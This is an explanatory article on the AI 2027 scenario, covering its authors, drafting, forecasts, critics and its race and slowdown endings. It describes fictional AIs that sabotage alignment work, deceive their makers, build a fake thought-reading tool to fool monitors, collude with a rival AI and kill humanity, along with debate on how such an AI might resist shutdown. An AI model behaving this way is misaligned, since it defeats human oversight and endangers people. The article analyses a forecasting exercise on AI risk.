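# Writing and Defending the AI 2027 Scenario: Scott Alexander, the AI Futures Project and Their Critics

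## What AI 2027 is and who made it

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a scenario that describes, month by month, how artificial intelligence might develop from the unreliable assistants of 2025 into superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on 3 April 2025, together with five research supplements. In the story, an American company automates its own research during 2027 and then finds signs that its newest AI is working against it. The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the company continues and AI kills humanity. In the slowdown ending, the company slows down and keeps its AI loyal to its makers.

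The authors offered the scenario as their best guess, not as a recommendation. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland said the team wrote down what it thought most likely on the large points, such as the rough dates and the government's growing role. It then had to fill in details that it knew were each improbable. Lifland recalled giving the AIs' exact goals in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

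Alexander, a psychiatrist, was already well known for his blog, Astral Codex Ten, which has a large following among people interested in AI, forecasting and philosophy. He joined the project in October 2024 as a part-time volunteer to help with writing and publicity. In his post *Introducing AI 2027*, he took no credit for the forecast itself. He compared his part in the launch interview to that of a Hollywood actor sitting next to a famine expert.

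### From a blog post to a nonprofit

The forecast goes back to Kokotajlo, who left a philosophy PhD to work at AI Impacts, a forecasting group, and then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research nonprofit. While there, he published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a year-by-year history of the near future, on 6 August 2021. He wrote an account of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that account were true, and so on. He argued that most stories are written backwards from an ending, whereas real events don't follow from a chosen ending. He meant to continue until the story reached a final outcome, good or bad, but published only as far as 2026. He later admitted that he had "chickened out", in an introduction that Manuel, a reader, copied to the Effective Altruism Forum.

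In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Clara Collier called the post's predictions "frighteningly accurate". Alexander suggests that OpenAI had noticed their accuracy when it hired Kokotajlo in 2022. Kokotajlo worked there on governance and scenario planning, and the job limited what he could say publicly about the future, so the sequel did not appear.

He quit OpenAI in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). On the AI Futures Project's blog, he says he left because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across cognitive work). Time reported that he refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left, with about $2 million of equity at stake. He and other current and former employees of AI companies also signed an open letter asking for a "right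 to warn" the public about dangers without retaliation.

Kokotajlo then founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that says it is funded mainly by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. Work on the scenario had started earlier. Lifland remembers writing a first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo, though Alexander says the project began that summer.

Lifland was a forecaster who ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative when the scenario appeared, and he had earlier worked on Elicit, an AI research assistant. Larsen, who joined in mid-2024, had done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard and specialised in AI chips. These three and Kokotajlo wrote the content, and Alexander rewrote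 it. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page also credits Jonas Vollmer for operations, Lightcone Infrastructure for the website, and a long list of reviewers. The reviewers include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who takes AI risk very seriously, and Gary Marcus, a persistent sceptic about language models.

### The story up to the vote

The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. They bungle ordinary errands and few people use them, but coding agents already save programmers hours or even days. The authors invented a company called OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one, and it leads its competitors by three to nine months. OpenBrain plans to build AI that is good at AI research and use it to build the next AI sooner.

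By early 2026, a model named Agent-1 lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster. The authors call this a progress multiplier of 1.5, meaning that the company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier applies only to algorithms. Growth in computing power, which the authors credited with about half of AI progress, continues at its usual rate.

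China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power at this point. In mid-2026 its government begins to merge the country's AI research around another fictional firm, DeepCent, and directs most new chips to a guarded site at a nuclear power plant. Late in the year OpenBrain releases a cheap version of Agent-1, the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest in Washington. Up to here the authors mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From January 2027 the AI's own contribution to research begins to change those trends. The authors thought that year's changes could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster than in the scenario.

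In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace of research. Safety staff find that it might be able to copy itself onto outside servers and survive there, and OpenBrain keeps it in-house. In February, Chinese intelligence steals its weights, the learned numbers that anyone with enough chips can use to run the model. The authors worked out the theft in some detail. The thieves use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers and copy about 4% of the roughly three-terabyte file from each. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little immediate damage.

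Agent-3 arrives in March 2027 and fully automates coding. AI 2027 bases that date on the *time horizon*, a measure from the AI testing organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI can complete with a given success rate, usually 50%. For coding tasks, the time horizon had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. AI 2027 argues that if the doubling time kept shrinking, by March 2027 AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled person years, with an 80% success rate. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a workforce equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times human speed. Research speeds up only fourfold, because extra coding labour brings diminishing returns and Agent-3 is still poor at judging which experiments are worth running.

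OpenBrain next trains it in that skill, and the *intelligence explosion* begins, in which AI speeds up AI research, producing more capable AI that speeds up the research further.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's leading system | Pace of algorithmic progress (humans alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 |
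| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

At the last of these rates, OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week. The *takeoff* is the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence. In the race ending it lasts nine months, from March to December 2027, although Alexander's launch post puts superintelligence in early 2028.

In the scenario, the President's advisers see an early version of Agent-3 in May, and the public gets a smaller version in July. By August the White House has plans to hand rival companies' data centres to OpenBrain if America's lead shrinks and, as a last resort, to strike Chinese data centres.

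Meanwhile the AIs have become *misaligned*, meaning that the goals they acquired in training differ from the ones their developers intended. OpenBrain writes its intentions in a document called the Spec and trains each model on it, but nobody can look inside the model to check the result. Most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions it can't distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest. This training produces an Agent-3 that flatters its users and covers up failures but does not plot against the company. Agent-4 does plot against it. It aims to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it sets about making its successor loyal to itself instead of to the Spec.

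In September, when Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as one would expect if Agent-4 had been sabotaging that work. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect the topics of deception and AI takeover during unrelated tasks. Both anomalies could have innocent explanations, but the safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 anyway. In October, a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*.

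After the public outcry, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The worried researchers tell the committee that the entire project now depends on a system that may be hostile. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind, so a pause would give away the lead unless America sabotaged the Chinese project or got a last-minute treaty. The chief executive proposes continuing at almost full speed with more safety training and closer monitoring. The committee then votes, and the scenario has one ending for each of the two possible results.

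### The supplements and the website

Alexander complained in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that many readers had missed the supplements, which in his view turned a "cool story" into a contribution to research. The AI Futures Project's *Research* page describes the five of them, and SHRM, an American association of human-resources professionals, lists who wrote each:

- In the compute forecast, Dean projects chip production and use. He arrives at models trained with 1,000 times the computing power of GPT-4, and at hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants at work inside a company by 2027.
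- In the timelines forecast, Nikola Jurkovic and Lifland estimate when AI will fully automate coding, building on METR's time horizons.
- In the takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long the rest of the way to superintelligence takes, and defend about one year as plausible.
- In the AI goals forecast, Kokotajlo goes through the goals that such systems might end up with and why they may not be the intended ones.
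- In the security forecast, Dean argues that companies will protect their models too weakly to prevent theft.

The website links the supplements to the plot in two ways. Expandable boxes in the text summarize a supplement at the month where it matters, so a reader who doubts the superhuman coder of March 2027 can find the reasoning there. A panel beside the text shows figures such as computing power and company revenue, which update as the reader scrolls.

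The story follows the supplements less closely than this layout suggests. Lifland told AXRP that the compute figures went more or less straight into the story, and that the team listed possible AI goals before picking one. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. The forecasts therefore mainly explained the team's reasoning and changed little in the story beyond the spacing of some milestones. The year 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's own estimate when the writing started and did not come from the timelines model, though a flaw in that model is still a flaw in the published case for 2027.

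When the team published, 2027 was its *mode*, the single most likely date. Its *medians*, the dates by which an event is as likely as not to have happened, were somewhat later. The mode and median differ when delays are possible. Alexander and the team gave the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest, each with a 30% chance of slowing AI down. A story that takes the likelier branch each time will contain none of them. But if the three are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is about 66%, which pushes the median later than the mode.

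The launch reached far more people than the team had expected. *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a post on the AI Futures Project's blog from the first weeks, reported almost a million visitors to the site and 166,000 views of Kokotajlo and Alexander's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. By then, members of the team had given talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. Lifland put the attention at about the 90th percentile of what he had thought possible, but was disappointed that so few people responded with good scenarios of their own. Alexander stayed on after the launch and wrote or co-wrote several of the team's early blog posts, including that one. He told readers of Astral Codex Ten that most of his writing on AI would probably appear on the team's blog for a while.

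## Turning a forecast into a readable story

### Drafts, wargames and reviewers

The text published in April 2025 was the last of several versions. Kokotajlo had also tried to write about 2027 before. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that his 2021 post originally continued to that year, when AI in the story began to automate its own development, but he found this part so confusing and uncertain that he deleted the last chapter and published the rest.

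Lifland's early 2024 draft was the new project's first attempt to get past that point. He told AXRP that many of its features survived, though much else changed and the final text was far better written. Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the high-level narrative. After Larsen joined in mid-2024, all three worked on every part of the content. Dean worked part-time for most of the project and wrote or helped write the parts about computing power and security. Starting in October 2024, Alexander rewrote a few drafts. Near the end, Larsen did much of the drafting while Lifland worked on the timelines and takeoff supplements. Alexander then rewrote the final version.

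The team kept the method Kokotajlo had used in 2021 and wrote the scenario forwards, one period at a time. According to the AI Futures Project, they started with the period up to mid-2025, continued until they reached an ending, then scrapped the result and did it again. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. That is easier to accept for the first draft than for the second, because they began the second knowing how the first had ended.

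Between drafts, the AI Futures Project ran tabletop exercises, a kind of wargame in which 8 to 14 people spend four hours acting out the development of AGI. The scenario website's main page says about 25 of these exercises informed the scenario. The project's credits page says "more than a dozen" in one place and over 30 in another, and the larger figure may include exercises held after the scenario was written. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists.

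The exercise starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the model. The team chose that month because it was the last point in the scenario that felt to them anywhere close to a robust prediction. From there, the games varied widely. Most ended with superintelligence, and all included cyberattacks. In some, governments did little and the leading company ended up in charge. China sometimes invaded Taiwan, and a few games escalated to a third world war. Every game assumed that a superhuman coder existed by April 2027, so the exercises couldn't test that forecast, though they could give the team ideas about how governments and companies might react.

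The team also sent drafts to over 100 people, or "hundreds" according to the credits page, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and technical work. David Abecassis, who gave ideas and feedback early on, wrote an alternative branch. A name on the list of reviewers is weak evidence that the person checked any given chapter. The pseudonymous critic titotal, who wrote a long critique of the timelines forecast, remarked that some reviewers saw only bits of the work. A commenter replied that Gary Marcus had received the full draft with all the background research, so it would be more accurate to say that he *read* only bits of it.

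### How much of it Alexander wrote

Alexander has described his part in different ways. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the team had asked him to help with the writing, and that several of its members were already heroes of his. In his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, he disclaimed credit for the forecast and for "the lion's share of the writing and publicity". He described his task as absorbing his colleagues' worldview well enough to do it justice. By July 2026 he put his share a little higher, recalling that he "did a lot of writing" for AI 2027.

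Lifland said that Alexander spent substantially less time on the project than any of the other authors, including the part-time Dean, but probably contributed a great deal to its success. The website credits the other four with the content and jokingly attributes "the fun parts" to Alexander and the boring parts to them. Titotal, however, introduced the scenario as a short story "penned by Scott Alexander".

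These accounts are mostly compatible because they describe different things. Alexander rewrote the final draft, so a good deal of the prose must be his, and "penned" is fair about the style but misleading about the substance. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean decided that China steals Agent-2 in February and that Agent-4 deceives its makers, and they chose the numbers, so someone who thinks the forecast is wrong is disagreeing mainly with them.

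Working on the scenario changed Alexander's mind on some points. In a later post on Astral Codex Ten, he described what he had taken from it, including the argument that smarter researchers can get more out of the same chips, so a shortage of computing power need not hold AI back for decades.

### Detail, and the missing shocks

Every detail a writer adds makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a story contains ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 11%. Readers tend to find a detailed story more likely than a vague one, because it is easier to picture. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

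Lifland accepted that vague statements are more likely to be true, but said specific ones give other people something to build on or reject. The website compares the task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. Nobody could get that right, but the American military still finds it useful to game out a war over Taiwan. The authors say that describing the whole scenario made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right.

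Agent-3, for example, reasons from March 2027 in "neuralese", long strings of numbers that it passes back to itself instead of writing its thoughts down in English. Its developers can no longer learn what it is thinking by reading its notes. AI 2027 adds that if the first AIs to automate research still think in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". A vaguer forecast of "misaligned AI by the end of the decade" would have left out this condition, so nobody could have disputed it.

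Readers have also disputed the lead given to OpenBrain, the fictional American company that *AI 2027* follows closely and places several months ahead of its rivals. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that such leads tend to shrink because researchers change employers, talk at parties and publish their results, and spies steal some of the rest. A member of the team replied that the wargames treat the companies separately. He had also come to think the race was closer than he had realised, which counted against this part of the story, though he still called it a reasonable guess.

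Surprises are a harder problem for the writer. A story that follows the most likely event at each step can be plausible in every month but quite implausible as a whole, because it is too calm. Lifland explained that if each month has a 3% chance of something "super crazy", the most likely course in any month is that nothing of the kind happens, so the finished story contains no such events. The scenario's main stretch runs for 33 months, from April 2025 to December 2027, and the chance of getting through all of them without a shock is 0.97^33, or about 37%. That leaves a 63% chance of at least one shock, and the average number is almost exactly one. If there are five independent kinds of shock, each with the same 3% monthly chance, the chance of avoiding all of them falls below 1%.

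One solution is to sample events by rolling dice for each month and writing in whatever comes up. The story would then have about the right number of shocks, though each particular shock would be improbable. Lifland thought the team probably hadn't done enough of this and perhaps should have sampled more strange events, but he recognised that critics could pick out any one of them and ask why the team expected it. The team never worked out exactly what it was optimising for. It tried to include as much detail as it could while staying plausible, and to keep the story from becoming too normal.

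### Which came first, the story or the forecasts

The compute and goals forecasts informed the story. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later and mostly explained choices already in the draft. Lifland thought that the compute figures were easy to adjust late in the process, but that changing the dates or the takeoff speed would have been a lot of work.

If the takeoff in AI 2027 were half as fast, its authors would have had to think through every decision again. At the October vote, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, which is making a year of algorithmic progress every week. In a slower takeoff, a two-month lead would matter much less, and both governments would have more time to react between milestones. Even keeping the speed and moving everything back by a year would have put the November 2028 presidential election in the middle of the intelligence explosion.

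Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, but they kept the story's dates. Alexander explained that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year and that "it would be annoying to change".

The website does not make this order very clear. The AI Futures Project's research page says that the timelines supplement "justifies" why a superhuman coder by 2027 is plausible, which fairly describes a document that defends a date. But the box in the March 2027 chapter is titled "Why we forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027" and begins with the timelines forecast, so a reader could easily conclude that the model produced the date.

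A forecast made after the story can still test it. If the model had predicted superhuman coders in 2045, the authors would have had a serious problem. But its results were spread over decades, so they would have supported a story set in 2028 or 2029 about as well.

### Two passages and the forecasts behind them

The main text for March 2027 describes Agent-3 as "a fast and cheap superhuman coder". *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines "superhuman coder" precisely. The company must be able to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. Each copy must do the coding tasks of AI research, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate when a company will first have such a system, and also give the combined estimate of three professional forecasters from FutureSearch.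 The figures below account for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. Each range leaves a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one.

| Forecaster | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

The story replaces these ranges with a single month and adds causes that the forecast doesn't contain. Lifland and Jurkovic extend trends in test results and estimate how long the remaining gaps will take to close, without specifying the inventions that close them. The story specifies two. One is neuralese, and the other is a training loop in which OpenBrain uses a great deal of computing power to get unusually good answers from a model, trains a new model to produce equally good answers with much less, and repeats the process. These inventions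 show the reader how an AI might get from clever assistant to superhuman coder, and they give specialists something specific to criticize.

The story leaves out the disagreement between the forecasters. None of the three medians is in 2027, and the earliest and latest are five years apart. The box beside the passage said that all the forecasters considered 2027 one of the most likely years, which was true of the models' results. The authors added to the box only in December 2025 that their medians, adjusted for outside factors, were somewhat later, and gave Lifland's 2030 as the example.

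The chapter for September 2027 simplifies even more. It says that Agent-4 "likes succeeding at tasks", likes advancing AI, and treats everything else as an annoying constraint, and compares it to a chief executive who wants to make a profit and obeys regulations only because he must. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) had set out six kinds of goals that an AI at the level of Agent-3, one generation earlier, might have. Kokotajlo and two co-authors each guessed how likely each kind was to feature prominently in the AI's behaviour. Each person's guesses add up to more than 100% because an AI can have several kinds of goals at once.

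| Possible goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the written Spec | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Doing what its developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Scoring well in training | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went along with good scores, such as knowledge or power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The story uses the fifth row for Agent-4, a defensible choice since all three gave it at least 50%. But they disagreed widely on other rows. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that scoring well would be a prominent goal, while Larsen gave it 5%. All three also gave at least 80% to a mixture in which the AI pursues different goals in different circumstances.

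The chief executive poorly represents such a mixture because he wants one thing throughout. The supplement's example is better. It describes a company with a humanitarian mission that pursues profit whenever the right course is debatable, but won't blatantly violate that mission. That company might behave well or badly depending on the situation, whereas Agent-4 in the main text is much easier to understand and to fear. The passage mentions "the risk of anthropomorphizing", but readers who don't open the box beside it will miss the warnings that Agent-4's goals are a complicated mess of drives and that the whole account is a speculative best guess.

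### Does the story persuade too well?

A gripping story affects its readers whether or not its forecast is sound, so the strong effect of *AI 2027* on readers is no evidence that it is right. On the New York Times podcast Interesting Times, the columnist Ross Douthat told Kokotajlo that reading it had given him about two hours of "pretty dark thoughts" before work and family took over. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times column, opens by telling the plot as though it were news, with Chinese spies already holding America's AI secrets and engineers discovering that their models deceive them.

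The writer SE Gyges makes almost the opposite complaint in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*. He argues that only someone already deeply invested in AI safety would think safety was the main point, because the thriller about the arms race with China overshadows it. He suggests that this may be because one of the authors rewrote the text to be more entertaining. That overstates the effect of Alexander's rewriting, since the race with China was part of both the content the other four wrote and the starting position of the wargames. Gyges may still be right about the effect on readers, because a stolen file and a threatened missile strike are easier to dramatise than a training process that doesn't distinguish honesty from the appearance of it.

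The team wanted the story to affect readers emotionally. Lifland said a scenario feels more pressing and real than an abstract argument, and that people are more likely to finish it. Alexander hoped it would either make short timelines "feel plausible" or get people to explain specifically why they disagreed. In the introduction that Manuel copied to the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo called the team highly uncertain and hoped only that the story would "rhyme with reality".

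The team responded to the worry about persuasion by inviting correction. The website offered $100 to anyone who found an error, and at least $250 to anyone who changed the team's mind about an important forecast so much that they would have written a substantially different story. It also offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, and bets to anyone who disagreed about a forecast. Most people who write about the future do less than this, and the offers gave critics a reason to check the work. They do less for ordinary readers, who would not check a simulation themselves. The team's doubts and disagreements are easiest to see in the supplements, and a reader can finish the story without opening any of them.

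### A smaller part in the sequel

The AI Futures Project published a sequel, *Plan A*, in July 2026. It describes the course the team would like the world to take, whereas *AI 2027* described the course it expected. In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains why he is not a listed author. He contributed a bit less writing than he had to *AI 2027*, which he called a difference of degree, not kind. He also wanted to discuss the plan more freely, with less risk of causing the team a public-relations problem, and he said that everything in the post was his opinion alone. In one draft he had called the plan's middle course between too fast and too slow the "Golden Path", but "the more dignified team members" removed the phrase.

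## Choosing and writing two endings

The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first, because the team found it the most plausible. The team then went back to the October 2027 vote and wrote a second branch. It says that it also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, and that this branch took several attempts. The team's remark that it wasn't aiming for any particular ending is therefore true only of the race ending. For the slowdown ending, it decided in advance that humans would still be in control, then looked for the most likely way to get there.

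The vote is 6–4 in both branches, so the story turns on two people changing their minds.

### The race ending

In the race ending, the majority votes to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain edits the Spec and retrains the model a little, which removes the warning signs but doesn't change its goals. Agent-4's main job is to design its successor, Agent-5, so it now faces the same problem its makers had, how to give a new AI the goals they want. It has 300,000 copies working on this at 60 times human speed, far more labour than OpenBrain's team of about ten human alignment researchers and many copies of Agent-3. Agent-4 does most of the work openly, because making Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 looks much like making it follow the Spec. When people ask about the suspicious parts, Agent-4 pretends they are too complicated to explain.

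Agent-4's goals are muddled, so instead of trying to copy them, it gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. By November, Agent-5 is running inside OpenBrain. It builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which gives correct answers in every test case and then wrongly reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. China is three months behind and its leader is frightened by his own researchers' warnings, so he offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why America should stop when it is winning, and the race goes on.

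After that, Agent-5 gains power mostly by being useful. By the end of 2027 it is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals, and AI 2027 describes December as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control. In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. China's newest AI, DeepCent-2, has different misaligned goals, but it recognizes what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two agree to support each other against the humans, and each warns its own government about the other side's new weapons. Both governments set up special economic zones, where AIs run robot factories with little regulation. By the end of the year the factories are making a million robots a month.

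In 2029 the two countries make peace. Their AIs propose replacing themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1. Its official goal is for both nations to flourish, but it is a compromise between two misaligned AIs, and it has no rival. For a while people live in luxury, with cures for most diseases and a generous basic income. In mid-2030, when humans are in the way of more factories and solar panels, Consensus-1 spreads a dozen biological weapons through major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and uses drones to kill the few survivors.

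Lifland told AXRP that the AIs wait this long because they are in no hurry and want to be nearly certain they can survive without people. The team chose the bioweapon as one concrete method and thought the outcome was "overdetermined" once misaligned AIs were running everything and everyone deferred to them.

*AI 2027 Response*, a post on LessWrong, questions two steps in this story. It argues that Agent-4 might be reluctant to build Agent-5 without strong guarantees about its goals, and might sabotage its own replacement. It also finds cooperation between Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI implausible because they are so unequal. *AI 2027* had already partly addressed the first point. Its Agent-4 holds back research that would lead to its replacement, and solves the problem of Agent-5's loyalty before building it. But it does this within a few weeks, which is a lot to assume even at 60 times human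 speed. The inequality seems less of a problem, since the weaker AI gains from a deal and the stronger one avoids a fight.

### Neuralese

The main technical difference between the two branches is whether people can read the AI's reasoning. To produce a word, a language model passes long lists of numbers up through a stack of layers. The top layer produces several thousand numbers, but the model must then pick a single word, and only that word can carry information from the upper layers back to the lower ones. A choice among 100,000 possible words carries log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, roughly as much information as one of those numbers. With neuralese, the model instead feeds the whole list back to the early layers, which could carry over 1,000 times more information. The AI Futures Project compares an ordinary model to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep writing down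 thoughts to remember them.

The drawback is slower training. When an ordinary model learns from an existing text, it can practise predicting all the words at once, because the earlier words are already known. With neuralese, each step also needs the list of numbers from the step before, so the model must go one word at a time. AI 2027 guessed that this was why no leading company, as far as its authors knew in April 2025, used neuralese in its best models. It expected the benefits to outweigh this drawback by April 2027, as techniques improved and companies spent more of their training on the later stages, where models practise tasks. It also suggested that something similar could happen without neuralese. For example, companies might train models to make their English reasoning look nice, and the models might learn to hide messages in it.

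In his takeaways on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander called the choice between neuralese and English "pivotal". If AIs both think and talk to each other in neuralese, researchers can't check whether thousands of copies are plotting together. If they use English, a weaker model that is too dumb to plot can read everything and raise the alarm. He hoped that researchers considering neuralese would remember it as "the decision that doomed humanity in that AI 2027 thing". He also said that, with luck, the technology that makes neuralese practical might provide simple, trustworthy interpreters for it.

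His summary simplifies the story slightly. He wrote that companies "stick with English" in the branch where humanity survives, but OpenBrain adopts neuralese in March 2027 in both branches. In the slowdown ending, it therefore has to give up neuralese after relying on it for seven months, with a competitor close behind.

### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down because of public pressure and its own fears. OpenBrain leaves Agent-4 running at first, but locks the memory bank that half a million copies have been using to share their thoughts. The copies now have to message each other in English, and they can no longer easily agree on a story. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask them all the same questions about their research. Each version claims that the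 work is too complicated for humans, but under further questioning they contradict each other. The researchers work out that Agent-4 has mostly learned how to read an AI's internal workings, and that it had been hiding this so that it could make the next AI loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts it down.

Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English, and OpenBrain avoids training those thoughts to look nice. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training rewards much the same things as Agent-4's did, but people would notice if it started to plot. The researchers try many training methods and read the resulting models' thoughts to see where the models depart from the Spec. Eventually they produce Safer-2, the first model in the series with the goals they intended.

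| System | Date in the slowdown ending | Pace of AI research (humans alone = 1) | Can people read its reasoning? | Does it have the intended goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | October 2027 | 70 | No | No |
| Safer-1 | October 2027 | 20 | Yes | No |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | About the same as Agent-4 | Yes | Yes |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | 200 | Not fully | The researchers think so |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | No figure given | No | The researchers disagree |

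The period of readable reasoning lasts only about four months. Safer-3 goes back to a design like Agent-4's, and OpenBrain relies on Safer-2 to follow Safer-3's thinking. Safer-3 designs Safer-4, a superintelligence. By then AIs have written most of the tests and most of the argument that the system is safe. Some researchers beg for more time, but DeepCent is too close behind. Reading the AI's thoughts gives people good reason to trust one AI, but after that they rely on each AI's judgment of the next, which works in the story.

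Meanwhile, power becomes concentrated in a small group. OpenBrain has lost its lead by slowing down, so the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies. OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, raising its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. The enlarged Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Some members fantasise about taking over the world by giving the AIs secret loyalties. They hold back partly because they fear their allies would betray them, and partly because an AI that thinks in English would have trouble hiding such a loyalty.

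The deal with China is much like the one in the race ending, except that the American AI is now on its makers' side. In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray the Chinese government. Under their deal, Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest, while a public peace treaty hides the arrangement. Safer-4 tells the White House everything. Around 2030, the AIs help Chinese protesters carry out a bloodless coup, and countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control.

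AI 2027 doesn't specify who ends up ruling. The committee could hand control of the AIs to Congress and eventually the public, or use it to end democracy, and the AI Futures Project calls both futures plausible. Two later descriptions leave out the first possibility. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote that the scenario ended in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Alexander has shortened this to "oligarchy or extinction".

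### Why there are two

Lifland gave AXRP several reasons for the second ending, though he said he was trying to remember which had mattered most. The team wanted to work out what success would look like and which decisions would separate it from failure. They also worried that a single ending would make them look more certain of disaster than they were. Two endings might also appeal to a wider range of readers by showing that the team took both outcomes seriously.

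He also described an ending that the team failed to write. In the story's slowdown, OpenBrain has an aligned model about three months after the vote. For a while the team tried to write a version that would still end well if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment. Every version seemed unrealistic, because a longer slowdown required governments to behave in ways they found very hard to believe. Lifland thought the team learned something from the failure about how difficult the politics would be if alignment needed a lot of time.

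The published ending therefore depends on alignment being easy enough to solve quickly. Lifland agreed that humanity gets luckier in this ending than it should. The authors gave different probabilities for it, but he thought all of them would accept that the people in the story could not be very confident of success. *Thoughts on AI 2027* goes further, calling the race ending the only realistic path and the slowdown an "exercise in hope" full of "wildly optimistic miracles". In their notes to the ending, the authors acknowledge making optimistic assumptions about alignment, so the two sides disagree mostly about how optimistic those assumptions are.

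### Would Agent-4 let people shut it down?

Much of the slowdown ending depends on Agent-4 doing very little while people lock its memory, question its copies and switch it off. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, asked Kokotajlo in an online discussion why Agent-4 wouldn't fight back. It runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and knows how researchers detect misalignment, so it should have expected the investigation.

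Kokotajlo said he had considered this objection while writing and had decided not to change the story. He gave four answers:

- Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but much worse at things like company politics. This could explain why it doesn't talk the committee out of the vote. It doesn't explain why it fails to use its hacking skills, which are superhuman in the story.
- If Agent-4 *could* win by persuasion, events would follow the race ending. As Kokotajlo recognised, this is really a reason to think the slowdown ending less likely.
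- The committee might decide in secret and lock the memory bank before Agent-4 found out. Dai replied that people would have to plan, code and test the lock first, which would be hard to hide from the system in charge of security.
- Escaping or hacking the data centres earlier would have been extremely risky. Dai replied that doing nothing was risky too, if a slowdown was a real possibility.

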